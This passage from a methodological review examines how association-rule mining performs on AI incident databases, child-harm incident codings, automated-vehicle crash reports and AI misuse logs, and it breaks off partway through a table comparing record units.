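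One alternative is to search the text of the reports. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) applied topic models and clustering, which group records that use similar words, to 3,494 AIM incidents. These methods don't need a list of items, so in principle they could find themes that no coder has named. The six themes they found were autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, deepfakes, ChatGPT and other generative AI, social media platforms, and algorithmic bias. Most of these are kinds of technology rather than combinations of harms, and all were already familiar from the news.

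The closest study that uses Apriori itself is about software bugs. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) took 385 faults from the public code repositories of AI agents, which are systems that plan actions and use external tools. They labelled each fault with its type, symptom and root cause. For example, the resulting rules linked failed authentication requests to code that mishandled expired credentials, and wrong time values to faulty date conversions.

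Those rules are believable, but they are the sort an experienced programmer would guess. Shah and colleagues judged rules by support and confidence, which do not correct for base rates, and one cause, mismatched data formats, accounts for 28% of the faults. There are also few records per fault type, about 11 on average (385 faults across 34 types). A survey of 145 developers supported the list of fault types, but the developers did not rate the rules. The study shows that Apriori can run on a small set of coded AI failures, though none of its records is a report of harm to a person.

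### Lifts from 1,331 child-related incidents

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides counts of harms from a collection of 1,331 public reports in which an AI system harmed or may have harmed somebody under 18. Of these reports, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Human coders labeled each incident with a primary failure mode, a harm to the individual child and a harm to the wider population.

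The most common failure mode, with 398 records, was violation of contextual norms, which means using or deploying a system in a way that breaks the expectations of its setting. For example, Snap's "My AI" chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The harm category of representation and dignity, which consists mostly of sexualized images, has 475 records, and 147 records involve both.

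The rule from the failure mode to the harm therefore has a confidence of 147/398, or 36.9%. The base rate of the harm is 475/1,331, or 35.7%, so the lift is 1.03. Jiao and colleagues published counts but no lifts, and they tested no hypotheses. The expected numbers, percentages and lifts in this table are new calculations from their counts.

| Failure mode | Harm | Joint records | Expected by chance | Confidence | Base rate | Lift |
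|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-norm violation (398) | Representation and dignity (475) | 147 | 142 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1.03 |
| Contextual-norm violation (398) | Sexualization or sexual exploitation (447) | 138 | 134 | 34.7% | 33.6% | 1.03 |
| Contextual-norm violation (398) | Psychological (409) | 117 | 122 | 29.4% | 30.7% | 0.96 |
| Malicious use (228) | Sexualization or sexual exploitation (447) | 100 | 77 | 43.9% | 33.6% | 1.31 |
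| Contextual-norm violation (398) | Public safety, population level (298) | 85 | 89 | 21.4% | 22.4% | 0.95 |
| Governance noncompliance (227) | Sexualization or sexual exploitation (447) | 78 | 76 | 34.4% | 33.6% | 1.02 |
| Misleading anthropomorphic design (146) | Psychological (409) | 49 | 45 | 33.6% | 30.7% | 1.09 |

Six of the seven pairings occur about as often as expected under independence. The most frequent one appears in five more records than expected, but chance alone would typically shift that count by about eight. Knowing that an incident involved a violation of contextual norms barely helps predict which of these harms the child suffered.

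Even the pairing of psychological harm with misleading anthropomorphic design is weak, with only four more joint records than expected by chance. One would expect a strong link, because this failure mode covers products that lead users to rely on them too much or to treat them as a person.

Malicious use and sexual harm are the exception, appearing together in 100 records. If the two were unrelated, 77 joint records would be expected, and a gap this large would arise about three times in 10,000. The association is unsurprising, since making sexual images of a classmate is clearly malicious use. The pair ranks fourth by number of joint records, so an analyst who sorted the rules by support would read three uninformative ones first.

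Jiao and colleagues report that harm occurs "most often with deployment-context, governance, and misuse failures rather than model defects". The counts support this, but mostly because coders assigned these failure modes most often. The raw counts are useful, though, for judging how many cases a control could address. Malicious use accounts for only 100 of the 447 sexual cases, so Jiao and colleagues are right that controls on misuse alone would miss most of them.

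The published pairings are also the ones least likely to have a high lift. A rule that predicts a harm found in 36% of all records cannot have a lift above 2.8, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Rules about rarer categories can have a higher lift. For example, the 75 privacy harms to individuals probably cluster with the 59 failures of privacy and data handling, although a rule linking privacy failures to privacy harms would be of little use. The coded dataset is public, so anyone could run Apriori on all of it.

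A further 112 incidents have no individual-level harm code because the reports lacked the detail to assign one. The table counts them as records without the harm. Excluding them raises the base rate of representation and dignity harm to 39.0%. Its lift with contextual-norm violations would then range from 0.95, if none of the 112 were such violations, to 1.32, if all were. The lift would stay at 1.03 if the missing codes were spread evenly. The link between malicious use and sexual harm is more robust, since its lift would be at least 1.20 however the 112 incidents were distributed.

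### Codes that cannot occur together

Jiao and colleagues allowed only one individual-level harm per incident, so no record lists two of those harms, even if they often affect the same child.

One worked example is the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The coders recorded loss of life, a type of physical harm, and reflected the psychological harm only in the failure mode, misleading anthropomorphic design. This is reasonable because it avoids counting one child twice. However, the scheme puts self-harm under psychological harm, so similar chatbot behavior can fall into different categories depending on whether the child survived.

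This may help explain the weak association in the last row of the table. If ten deaths with the same failure mode, out of the collection's 1,331 incidents, had also received a psychological code, the joint count would rise from 49 to 59 and the lift from 1.09 to 1.28, making the association significant at the 5% level.

Allowing only one failure mode per incident causes a similar loss of information. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded a reliability failure. They also noted that no human had confirmed the alert before the police responded, but the counts do not include this. A school considering such a system would want to know how often a false alarm and a missing human check occur together, but Apriori cannot compute that frequency from these records.

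The coding scheme can also create associations. All but two of the 1,331 incidents have a population-level harm code, so the finding that harm to a child is "frequently linked" to wider harm largely follows from the coding. In the strongest such link, harm to a child's representation and dignity occurs with toxic content in the population. In Almendralejo, Spain, where students made fake nude images of their classmates, the same images were given both codes, so a rule connecting the codes would describe one event in two ways.

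Allowing more labels per incident recovers some of the lost combinations. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC with up to two harms and every failure mode that applied. They found hallucination and improper use together in cases where someone presented AI-generated falsehoods in court without checking them. If each record had allowed only one failure mode, the coders would have had to leave out either the system's error or the user's.

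Hallucination appears in 56 of the 499 incidents and improper use in 23. If the two were independent, they would appear together in only two or three records, so even eight joint records would give a lift of about 3. This pair is a much better candidate for a useful rule than the common pairings in the child-related data. It also resembles the rule about fabricated text and court filings in the ten-record example.

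Coders could record several failure modes per incident but seldom did. Li and colleagues' counts for individual failure modes add up to 557 codes. If every incident received at least one code, at most 58 incidents (12%) can have more than one. That leaves at most 58 records for counting all the possible combinations of the 14 failure modes.

The limit of two harms per incident also biases the counts. When an incident involved more than two, the coders kept the most severe, judged by the scale of the affected group and the size of the possible harm. Milder harms therefore tend to be missing from incidents with several severe harms, and mild and severe harms could appear to occur together only rarely in Apriori's results.

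Some codes also record assumptions, because the coders imagined the worst case when a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed. When a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, for example, the coders assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significantly. These codes look the same as codes for documented injuries, so a mined rule could connect harms that nobody has confirmed.

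Li and colleagues also read the incidents behind each common pairing, which Apriori cannot do. Malicious use was the most frequent failure mode for four categories of harm: autonomy, political and economic, psychological, and financial. Deepfakes accounted for most of the incidents in all four. Apriori would output impersonation, political disinformation, fake pornography and scams as four separate rules, although they share a technique. Malicious use also appears in 40% of all incidents, so it would often accompany any harm by chance.

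### Overlapping groups and companies in the AIID

Richards and colleagues studied co-occurrence among harmed groups rather than harms, assigning each of 962 AIID incidents to one or more groups. Members of the public appeared in 39% of incidents, users of the system in 35%, and vulnerable people in 34%.

The overlap figures use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of incidents that involve both groups by the number that involve either. The index does not adjust for base rates, so it would be about 0.21 for harm to users and harm to vulnerable people even if the two were unrelated. A value near 0.21 is therefore not evidence of a link between them.

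A set of items does not show whether two codes apply to the same victim or to different ones. In Incident 58, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex gave racist and violent replies. Its users included people outside any vulnerable group, and the replies could also affect vulnerable people who never used it. When "vulnerable" occurs with "public", however, both codes often describe the same person, such as a child who has to attend school.

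A stronger association in this study is between big technology companies and harm to users. When such a company had both developed and deployed the system, users were harmed in 76% of incidents, or 174 in all. The base rate is 35%, so the lift is about 2.2. Other percentages in the study imply that there were more incidents of this kind, which would reduce the lift to about 1.7. Most of these cases involve social media or Tesla cars.

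That rule would pass most tests, but it has an ordinary explanation. A company that runs its own consumer product can harm its users directly, whereas the victim of a deepfake may never have used the software. Similarly, 80% of incidents with no known developer or deployer involve deepfakes, which are easy to post anonymously. Both rules reflect how companies and individuals distribute AI. They may help a regulator decide whom to hold responsible, but they do not reveal an unrecognised harm.

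### Severity ratings in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has the most suitable structure for mining co-occurring harms. It assigns each incident to only one risk domain but rates its severity in ten harm categories: physical, infrastructure, property, financial and environmental harm, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Any two of these can therefore occur together. The ten categories form only 45 pairs, so a correction for multiple tests would be fairly mild.

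The tracker has a view that shows incidents with at least moderate harm in several categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the number of these incidents almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. This is the closest published figure to a count of co-occurring harms across a whole database. But it doesn't show which harms occurred together more often than expected, and the increase may only reflect more reports.

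To mine the ratings, an analyst has to turn a 0-to-5 scale into items that are either present or absent. Giudici and colleagues show how much the cut-off affects the results. In the June 2026 export, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten are rated 5.

If a rating of 1 or more counts as financial harm, at least 1,176 incidents (79%) have it. Almost any rule that predicts financial harm would then have high confidence, and none could have a lift above 1.27. With a cut-off of 2, at most 332 incidents qualify. With a cut-off of 5, only ten do, which is too few to analyze most combinations of harms.

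A rating of 1 seems to mean little or no harm. The entry for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes is rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for both direct malicious content and inferred privacy harm. With a cut-off of 1, Apriori would treat the crashes as involving all three harms. A cut-off of 2 or 3 is more sensible, but the right choice may differ between harms. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the scale compares severity within each category, so a 3 for privacy is not equivalent to a 3 for physical injury.

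Each harm also has three ratings. The direct rating covers immediate harm, the indirect rating covers secondary effects, and the inferred rating covers harm that the model deduced from the description. Treating every rating as an item would produce 30 items and 435 pairs, 30 of which would link two ratings of the same harm. It would be better to start with the ten direct ratings and repeat the analysis with several cut-offs, since a rule that appears at only one cut-off deserves little trust.

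### Agreement between human coders

Two coders independently classified 150 of the child-related incidents. Jiao and colleagues measured the coders' agreement before disagreements were resolved, using Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), and found 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones, so they treat their findings on failure modes as provisional.

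Random errors make real associations look weaker. Suppose that a coder gets a code right with probability q and otherwise picks one at random in proportion to the base rates. Two coders then agree beyond chance only when both are right, so alpha is roughly q². This gives a q of about 0.85 for harms and 0.82 for failure modes. A joint record is informative only if both of its codes are right, so:

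recorded lift − 1 = 0.85 × 0.82 × (true lift − 1) ≈ 0.70 × (true lift − 1)

A recorded lift of 1.03 would correspond to a true lift of about 1.05, and one of 1.31 to about 1.44. The coders later discussed and resolved their disagreements across the full dataset, so the real correction should be smaller. Random coding errors therefore cannot explain why the common pairings are so close to independence.

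Coding errors matter more when there are few records. Suppose two harms occur together in four incidents, and each incident has a 70% chance of being coded correctly for both. There is about a one-in-three chance that fewer than three of the incidents will be coded correctly, in which case a minimum count of 3 would probably exclude the pair.

Systematic coding errors are harder to deal with than random ones. Agreement was lowest where coders had to distinguish contextual-norm violations from governance noncompliance, or improper use from malicious use. The only clear association in the table, between malicious use and sexual harm, depends on the second distinction. If coders had classified 20 of the 100 sexual-harm cases under malicious use as improper use instead, the lift would fall from 1.31 to 1.15 and would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

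### Coding by language models

Language models can classify far more incidents than people can, and the MIT tracker relies on them. According to Mylius, a model first summarises the reports and identifies the harms, and a separate request then rates their severity. The second request leaves out the articles' commentary, which had contributed to misclassifications. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. That estimate dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

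With a cut-off of 2, a one-point error can create or remove an item. Errors that affect several ratings at once are the most dangerous for rule mining. Suppose two unrelated harms each occur in 50 of 1,498 incidents, so they would share one or two records by chance. If a model overrates both harms in 15 other, unusually dramatic reports, they will share about 17 records and have a lift of about 6. The rule would pass a significance test, because the test does not account for coding errors.

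*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used news in several languages to build 54,386 incident records, each of which can have more than one risk domain. Two unrelated items that each appear in 2% of these records would occur together in about 22 records by chance, compared with 0.6 in the MIT export. An analyst could detect a doubling of that count quite easily, but not when only a few records are expected.

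The labels are the weakest part of the analysis. Zhang and colleagues had experts correct a model's draft labels for 2,285 incidents. The experts agreed fairly well, with a kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.74, though starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement. A fine-tuned language model then labelled the full collection, but its macro-F1 score on the detailed risk categories was only 0.37. Macro-F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model assigns, giving rare categories the same weight as common ones.

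Such a low score suggests that the model handles many rare categories badly, and a new combination would probably appear in those categories. If the model often assigns two similar categories to the same report because it cannot distinguish them, Apriori will find a strong rule between them. The broader domains, where the model's macro-F1 is 0.61, are safer to mine.

Duplicates also remain. When Zhang and colleagues tested how well the software grouped articles about the same event, it produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents. They had chosen strict grouping rules because a looser method merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident. Merging unrelated events would distort co-occurrence counts more than duplicates do, because every harm in the group would seem to occur with every other.

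*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract responses to incidents, such as apologies and lawsuits, from 9,705 entries in the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. The entries it classified average about 3.5 response codes each, so the data would suit Apriori well, although the items are responses, not harms. A second model judged 86.7% of a sample of 375 extracted statements faithful to the source article, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

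If a model misreads non-English articles in a consistent way, it can link a mistaken code to whatever is common in the countries those articles cover. Popchanovska and colleagues also kept incidents that appeared in more than one database, so an analyst would have to merge the duplicates before mining.

Human and automated coding may even lead to opposite conclusions. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incident reports and found that most harms affected the person using the system. Li and colleagues, who discuss that study, coded their own 499 incidents by hand and found that most harms affected someone else. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because deepfakes usually harm third parties. But the studies differ in both their incidents and their coding, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Coding one set of incidents with both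 methods would show how much the coding method changes the result.

An analyst can check a surprising rule without recoding the whole database. The MIT tracker stores a short justification for each classification, so the analyst can quickly review the records behind the rule and discard it if the codes are wrong. This review won't reveal rules hidden by missing codes. To estimate how many rules are hidden, an analyst would have to recode a random sample of the other records by hand.

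## Apriori applied to automated-vehicle crash reports

Several research teams have run Apriori on automated-vehicle crashes, the closest the method has come to direct use on incidents involving AI systems. These records have an advantage over press-based ones because US companies must report certain crashes even if no journalist notices them. The rules are mostly disappointing, and many only restate which company drives which car, what the weather was like, or how the company found out about the crash.

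### Who has to report a crash

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports for two kinds of vehicle technology under its Standing General Order. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human constantly supervises it. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) do all the driving, at least under some conditions. Only companies named in the order have to report, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) puts their number at 106.

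NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. A company must report a serious crash on a public road within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A crash is serious if somebody died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, a crash is also serious if a vehicle needs towing afterward, and companies report less serious crashes monthly.

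The 2025 revision, in force since June 16 of that year, removed many minor crashes from the monthly reports. A company now has to report a crash with likely damage of $1,000 or less only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. NHTSA wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle had hit a stationary automated one. The revision also dropped the one-day deadline for some crashes and eliminated most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies.

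These thresholds can themselves produce association rules. A Level 2 crash that only dents a bumper never enters the data, so Level 2 records tend to include airbag deployments or injuries, while automated-driving records often do not. Since June 2025, a low-damage report on an automated vehicle almost always means that the vehicle hit something. Apriori would give "low damage → automated vehicle struck something" a confidence close to 1.0, and an analyst comparing it with earlier years might wrongly conclude that the vehicles had become more likely to hit things.

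California has collected its own reports. Under its earlier rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, companies with a testing permit had ten days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. The data therefore include minor scrapes, but they cover only California and leave out most consumer driver-assistance systems. Since April 28, 2026, collision reports have had to align with NHTSA's, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Researchers have so far mined the older reports.

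### From 2,703 reports to 9,165 rules

Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) give the fullest account of the method on national data in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*. They started with 2,703 NHTSA records from 2021 to July 2024 and reduced them to 2,380, each with 31 variables. They dropped variables that were more than half empty, wrote "Unknown" for missing categories and filled in missing numbers with the most common value. Filling in numbers this way can create associations. If one manufacturer rarely knows its cars' speeds, all its blanks receive the same speed, and Apriori may then link the manufacturer with that speed.

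They removed duplicates by report number. That catches updated versions of one report but not two companies' reports on the same crash, which have different numbers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides a separate incident number for matching such reports, but that number is sometimes missing or wrong.

Before mining, Palit and colleagues sorted the records with k-means clustering, which forms a chosen number of groups so that each record is close to its group's average. K-means works only with numbers, so they gave every category a numerical code. The order of the codes is arbitrary. If Honda were 5, Tesla 20 and Toyota 21, k-means would place Tesla much closer to Toyota than to Honda. They chose four groups, one dominated by Level 4 vehicles and three by Level 2 vehicles, mostly Teslas.

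They then ran Apriori in each group with a minimum support of 5%, a minimum confidence of 0.6, a minimum lift of 1.2 and at most three items per rule. This gave 9,165 rules, and they published ten from each group. Five of the published rules show the range.

| Group | Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | Dry road, reported by Zoox → Toyota | 0.08 | 1.00 | 13.26 |
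| Level 2 | Cloudy or rainy, reported by Tesla → wet road | 0.30 | 0.99 | 2.22 |
| Level 2 | Front damage, wet road → hit a fixed object | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.15 |
| Level 2 | Learned of crash by telematics → airbag deployed, reported by Tesla | 0.22 | 0.88 | 3.08 |
| Level 2 | Moderate injury → Level 2, reported by Honda | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.56 |

The rule with the highest lift in the study links dry-road reports from Zoox, a robotaxi company, to Toyotas. Every Zoox report from a dry road involves a Toyota, while Toyotas make up 7.5% of the Level 4 group, a figure found by dividing the rule's confidence by its lift. The rule reflects which cars Zoox was testing and provides no information about crashing. The next rule links rain to wet roads.

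The rule about fixed objects is more interesting because it might reflect cars leaving wet roads while their drivers rely on assistance. It doesn't show that the technology contributed, since drivers without assistance also slide off wet roads into fixed objects, and the study has no crashes without driver assistance for comparison.

### Rules that follow from definitions

In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with 615 Californian crash reports from April 2018 to January 2024. They kept the 322 in which the vehicle was driving itself and two parties were involved, and sorted them into standard scenarios. For the rear-end crashes, they looked for rules of three to six items that predicted the scenario from the road, the lighting and what the automated vehicle was doing.

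The first run produced 342,153 rules, more than a thousand per crash. Li and colleagues screened these by support, confidence, lift and their own earlier findings, removed duplicates and published 21. They do not report the cut-offs, so nobody could repeat the selection exactly.

Li and colleagues' most frequent rule links automated vehicles that had stopped at a traffic signal near an intersection to the crash scenario "lead vehicle stopped" (support 0.168, confidence 0.969, lift 1.73). The rule is close to a tautology because the automated vehicle is the lead vehicle in nearly all these crashes. Their software also assigned the scenario from coded fields that include the vehicles' movements before the crash, so both sides of the rule contain much the same information.

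The published figures fit a set of 184 rear-end crashes, so the lowest support in the tables, 0.022, represents four crashes. Three of the rules, all about automated vehicles yielding before a left turn, rest on four crashes each, probably the same four. The lead vehicle had stopped in 56% of the rear-end crashes, so four chosen at random would all involve a stopped lead vehicle about 10% of the time, before any correction for the number of rules tried.

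The rule most likely to be useful concerns human drivers who hit an automated vehicle while changing lanes or making some other manoeuvre. In all eight crashes in which the automated vehicle was going straight along a marked road with parked cars, away from intersections, the driver behind was making such a manoeuvre. The lift is 4.49. The probability of getting eight out of eight by chance is about three in a million, but a Bonferroni correction for 342,153 rules sets the threshold at about 1.5 in ten million, so the rule fails. It might well have passed if the researchers had tested only rules about parked cars.

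### How a reporting channel becomes a rule

Companies have to report only the crashes they know about. Some cars use telematics to send data to the maker as soon as an airbag deploys, while other makers may learn of a crash from a customer's complaint days or weeks later, if at all. NHTSA warns that a maker with better data may report more crashes because it is aware of more. Telematics can also show that an airbag deployed without showing whether anybody was hurt, whereas an injured customer who complains will probably mention the injury.

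Suppose two makers' cars have identical crashes. One maker detects 80% of them through telematics but learns of the injury in only a tenth of the detected crashes that caused one. The other relies on complaints and learns of 30% of crashes with a moderate injury and 5% of the rest.

| | Maker with telematics | Maker relying on complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual crashes with moderate injury | 300 | 300 |
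| Records | 800 | 125 |
| Records coded "moderate injury" | 24 | 90 |

In these records, the rule from the second maker to moderate injury has a support of 0.10, a confidence of 0.72 and a lift of 5.8. It would pass a significance test and every threshold that Palit and colleagues used, even though the two makers' cars are equally safe.

The rule Palit and colleagues found linking moderate injuries to Honda could have arisen from the reporting channel if Honda hears of most crashes from its customers. They note that Tesla's reports in the same group come mostly from telematics and often lack injury details. An analyst could test this explanation by mining telematics reports and complaints separately. If the link to Honda disappears among crashes that all the makers learned of in the same way, it came from the reporting channel.

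Missing answers can have a similar effect. One rule in the same group is that Level 2 crashes under normal road conditions happen in daylight, with a confidence of 0.79 and a lift of 4.49. Together, these figures imply that only 18% of the group's crashes happened in daylight, which is hard to believe. *Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* (2025), a study of 3,015 driver-assistance and 1,085 automated-driving records from NHTSA, found that 79% of driver-assistance crashes happened in the daytime.

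The likely explanation is that many records in this group have "Unknown" in several fields, as Palit and colleagues observe. A company that describes the road conditions usually describes the lighting too, and 79% of the time that lighting was daylight, the same share as in the larger study. The rule therefore reflects differences in how complete the reports are, and its real lift is probably about 1.

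### Validation without new records

None of these three studies tested its rules on held-out records. *Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* has a step called validation, which kept rules with a lift above 1 and a confidence above 0.6, then removed redundant or common-sense rules by hand. Both checks use the same records that produced the rules. Removing common-sense rules also makes the remaining list look more original without making it more reliable, because chance findings are often surprising.

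The study sensibly set a lower support threshold for severe and fatal crashes (1%) than for milder ones (5% to 20%), to avoid losing rare but dangerous combinations. In the automated-driving data, 1% is about 11 crashes if the study calculated support over all the records, and fewer if it mined the severe crashes separately.

Errors in how Palit and colleagues coded the data may have affected their conclusions more than any threshold. They report that Level 5 systems, particularly in Jaguars, are associated with minor crashes or crashes without injuries. A Level 5 system could drive itself in all circumstances, but the Jaguars in NHTSA's data are mostly Waymo robotaxis, which are Level 4. A sample of the raw data in the paper includes a Waymo Jaguar whose software version is "5th Gen", so they probably mistook the fifth generation of Waymo's software for Level 5 automation.

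The paper's severity figures also conflict. It states that 89% of crashes caused no casualties, which would leave about 119 automated-driving crashes with casualties. Yet it reports 243 minor injuries in rear-end crashes alone, perhaps because "minor" includes crashes without injuries. Rules that predict severity are at most as reliable as these labels.

Even with accurate labels, the comparison between automated driving and Level 2 would be unfair. The study concludes that automated driving reduces crash severity, but companies must report minor crashes for automated driving and not for Level 2. This difference in reporting would make the average severity lower for automated driving even if the two were equally safe.

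### What NHTSA's analysts counted

NHTSA staff have analysed the same source without rule mining. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, and Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented counts from 1,493 unique automated-driving crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. A team of analysts read the written narratives as well as the coded fields and assigned each crash a type. Espeland states twice in the slides that "no safety claims are being made".

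Both the counts and the mined rules show that other vehicles run into automated ones from behind, often while the automated vehicle is stationary, but the proportions differ. Wiacek found 446 rear-end crashes, and the automated vehicle hit the one in front in only 3% of them. *Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* puts that share at 26%.

Part of the gap comes from vehicles that a human was driving at the time. But even among the crashes the study places in automated mode, its percentages imply that the automated vehicle was at fault for the contact in about 16%. In Wiacek's counts, with the system still engaged at impact, the figure was 6 of 418, or 1.4%. The two analyses cover different periods, but a difference this large more likely comes from how they classified the crashes. NHTSA's figures are more credible because people read the narratives.

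Palit and colleagues found that 40% of the vehicles in their Level 4 group had stopped before the crash, and suggested a problem with how the vehicles recognise their surroundings. But a vehicle may also stop because it has recognised its surroundings correctly. Wiacek's analysts recorded why vehicles had stopped or slowed before being hit from behind, and the reasons include red lights, stop signs and traffic jams.

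Patterns in the data also change as companies change how they operate. Crashes without a safety driver rose from 5% of the total in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Of the crashes with a safety driver present and the system engaged, 57% were rear-end crashes, but the share was 25% for crashes without a safety driver. A rule that predicted rear-end crashes well in 2021 would therefore perform much worse on recent records, so it is worth testing rules on later data.

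Espeland reports a pattern that the rule-mining studies did not. Of the crashes in which another vehicle sideswiped a driverless one travelling in the same direction, 24% happened during a passenger pick-up, compared with none when a safety driver was operating the system. In both cases she quotes, a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing car. Cars with safety drivers may carry fewer passengers, so the figures don't show that removing the driver causes these crashes. Even so, a company might be able to prevent some of them, for example with a warning before the door opens.

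Apriori could find this only if the data had an item for passenger doors. Palit and colleagues used the narratives only to identify the level of automation. Espeland gives a similar example of a car that drove into a chain hanging across part of a parking lot. NHTSA's analysts gave chains, cables and ropes their own category, but in the mined data the chain could appear in a rule only as "other fixed object".

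### Comparison groups and miles driven

A rule mined from crash reports alone can't show that a vehicle is prone to crashes, because it doesn't account for miles driven. Palit and colleagues conclude from a rule with a lift of 8.81 that automated Jaguars are "prone to rear-end collisions". But if Jaguars accounted for 60% of rear-end crashes and 80% of the miles driven by automated vehicles, their rate of rear-end crashes per mile would be less than half that of the other vehicles. *Association Analysis of ADAS and ADS Accidents* similarly infers that driver-assistance cars with more than 50,000 miles on the odometer are more likely to crash, although the number of such cars on the road and their annual mileage are unknown. The paper lists the lack of exposure data among its limitations.

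*Association rule mining of damage severities in autonomous vehicle rear-end crashes* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison group. The researchers took 634 Californian reports from April 2018 to April 2024 and collected 2,013 rear-end crashes of human-driven vehicles within 50 feet of the automated-vehicle crashes and in the same time window. A rule that appears in both sets probably reflects the street, so rules found only among the automated vehicles deserve more attention.

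Ren and colleagues report distinct patterns for automated vehicles. The factors that dominate most of their rules include roadside parking, traffic signals, intersections and two-way roads without a median. Roadside parking also appears in Li and colleagues' rules, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both teams used Californian reports from nearly the same years, so many of the crashes must be the same.

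Nearby human crashes are not a substitute for miles driven either, because a robotaxi may pass the same corner fifty times a day. The two sets may also differ in severity, because companies had to report every scrape, while human drivers often don't call the police over one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) studied NHTSA's records of Level 4 vehicles and first excluded 25% of the unique records because the vehicle was not on a public road, a human was driving, or no crash had occurred. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes less severe than those people typically report to police, which left only about one in six unique records suitable for a comparison with human drivers.

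Looking at one kind of road at a time also makes comparisons fairer, since people mostly use driver assistance on motorways while automated vehicles mostly drive on slower streets. Astle and Haus (2026) did this in *Driving with Influence* with 1,375 NHTSA records. They report 657 for driver assistance and 715 for automated driving, which add up to three fewer than the total. They combined rule mining with a new measure called "influence", which their abstract names but does not define. The vehicles' movements before the crash and the type of collision were among the features that best distinguished the two technologies. Astle and Haus call the results exploratory, which is reasonable, because separating the roads does not remove the differences in reporting and mileage between the technologies.

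IIHS asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in May 2026, saying that the order is an early-warning system and not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can still request mileage when it investigates a particular defect. This is a sensible way to use the reports, and close to treating an association rule as a signal to investigate, but it leaves outside researchers without the mileage they need to calculate crash rates.

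California may provide data on how much automated vehicles drive. The California DMV says the state's new regulations introduce monthly and quarterly reports covering miles traveled, braking events, system failures and immobilised vehicles. Total mileage would be enough to compare crash rates between companies. To check an association rule about wet roads or parked cars, an analyst would also need to know how many of those miles the vehicles drove in the rain or past parked cars.

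## Misuse logs and threat reports

An AI company can count ordinary use, which news databases and crash reports leave out. If it keeps harmless sessions alongside flagged ones, it can calculate confidence and lift without guessing how many events went unreported. But classifiers assign most of the labels in such a log, so a rule linking two kinds of misuse usually shows only that the classifiers tend to flag them together.

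### What a log can show

A misuse log usually records only what happens inside the product. It may show that a user asked for a fraudulent message, but it seldom shows whether anyone received the message or lost money. When a woman in Guelph lost $14,000 to a deepfake scam, a database built from press reports could record both the fake video and the loss. The log of the tool that made the video probably contains only a request for a video.

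The order in which a company checks its sessions can also create association rules. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers screen inputs and outputs with fast classifiers, send flagged interactions to slower and more thorough ones, and periodically review aggregated logs for failures that the fast classifiers miss. Any label that only a slower classifier assigns will therefore always appear with a flag from a fast one.

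This can make unrelated features look connected. Suppose that 10% of all sessions are in Spanish, 10% involve role-play, and the two features are independent of each other and of flagging. If the slower classifiers detect both features but run only on the 1% of sessions that the fast ones flag, each feature will appear in the log for 0.1% of all sessions, and both together for 0.01%. The lift is then 100 instead of 1. An analyst can avoid the error by calculating lift only among flagged sessions, or by running the slower classifiers on a random sample of the rest.

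### Messages, sessions and accounts

A company can treat a message, a session, an account or a group of linked accounts as the record, and the choice changes a rule's confidence and lift. In an invented log of 1,000 accounts, each account has ten sessions of ten messages. Thirty messages involve fraud and another 30 involve harassment. Ten accounts have both in the same session, and another ten have both in different sessions. The remaining ten fraud messages and ten harassment messages come from ten people who each use one account for fraud and another for harassment.

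| Record | Number of records | With fraud | With harassment | With both | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100,000 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
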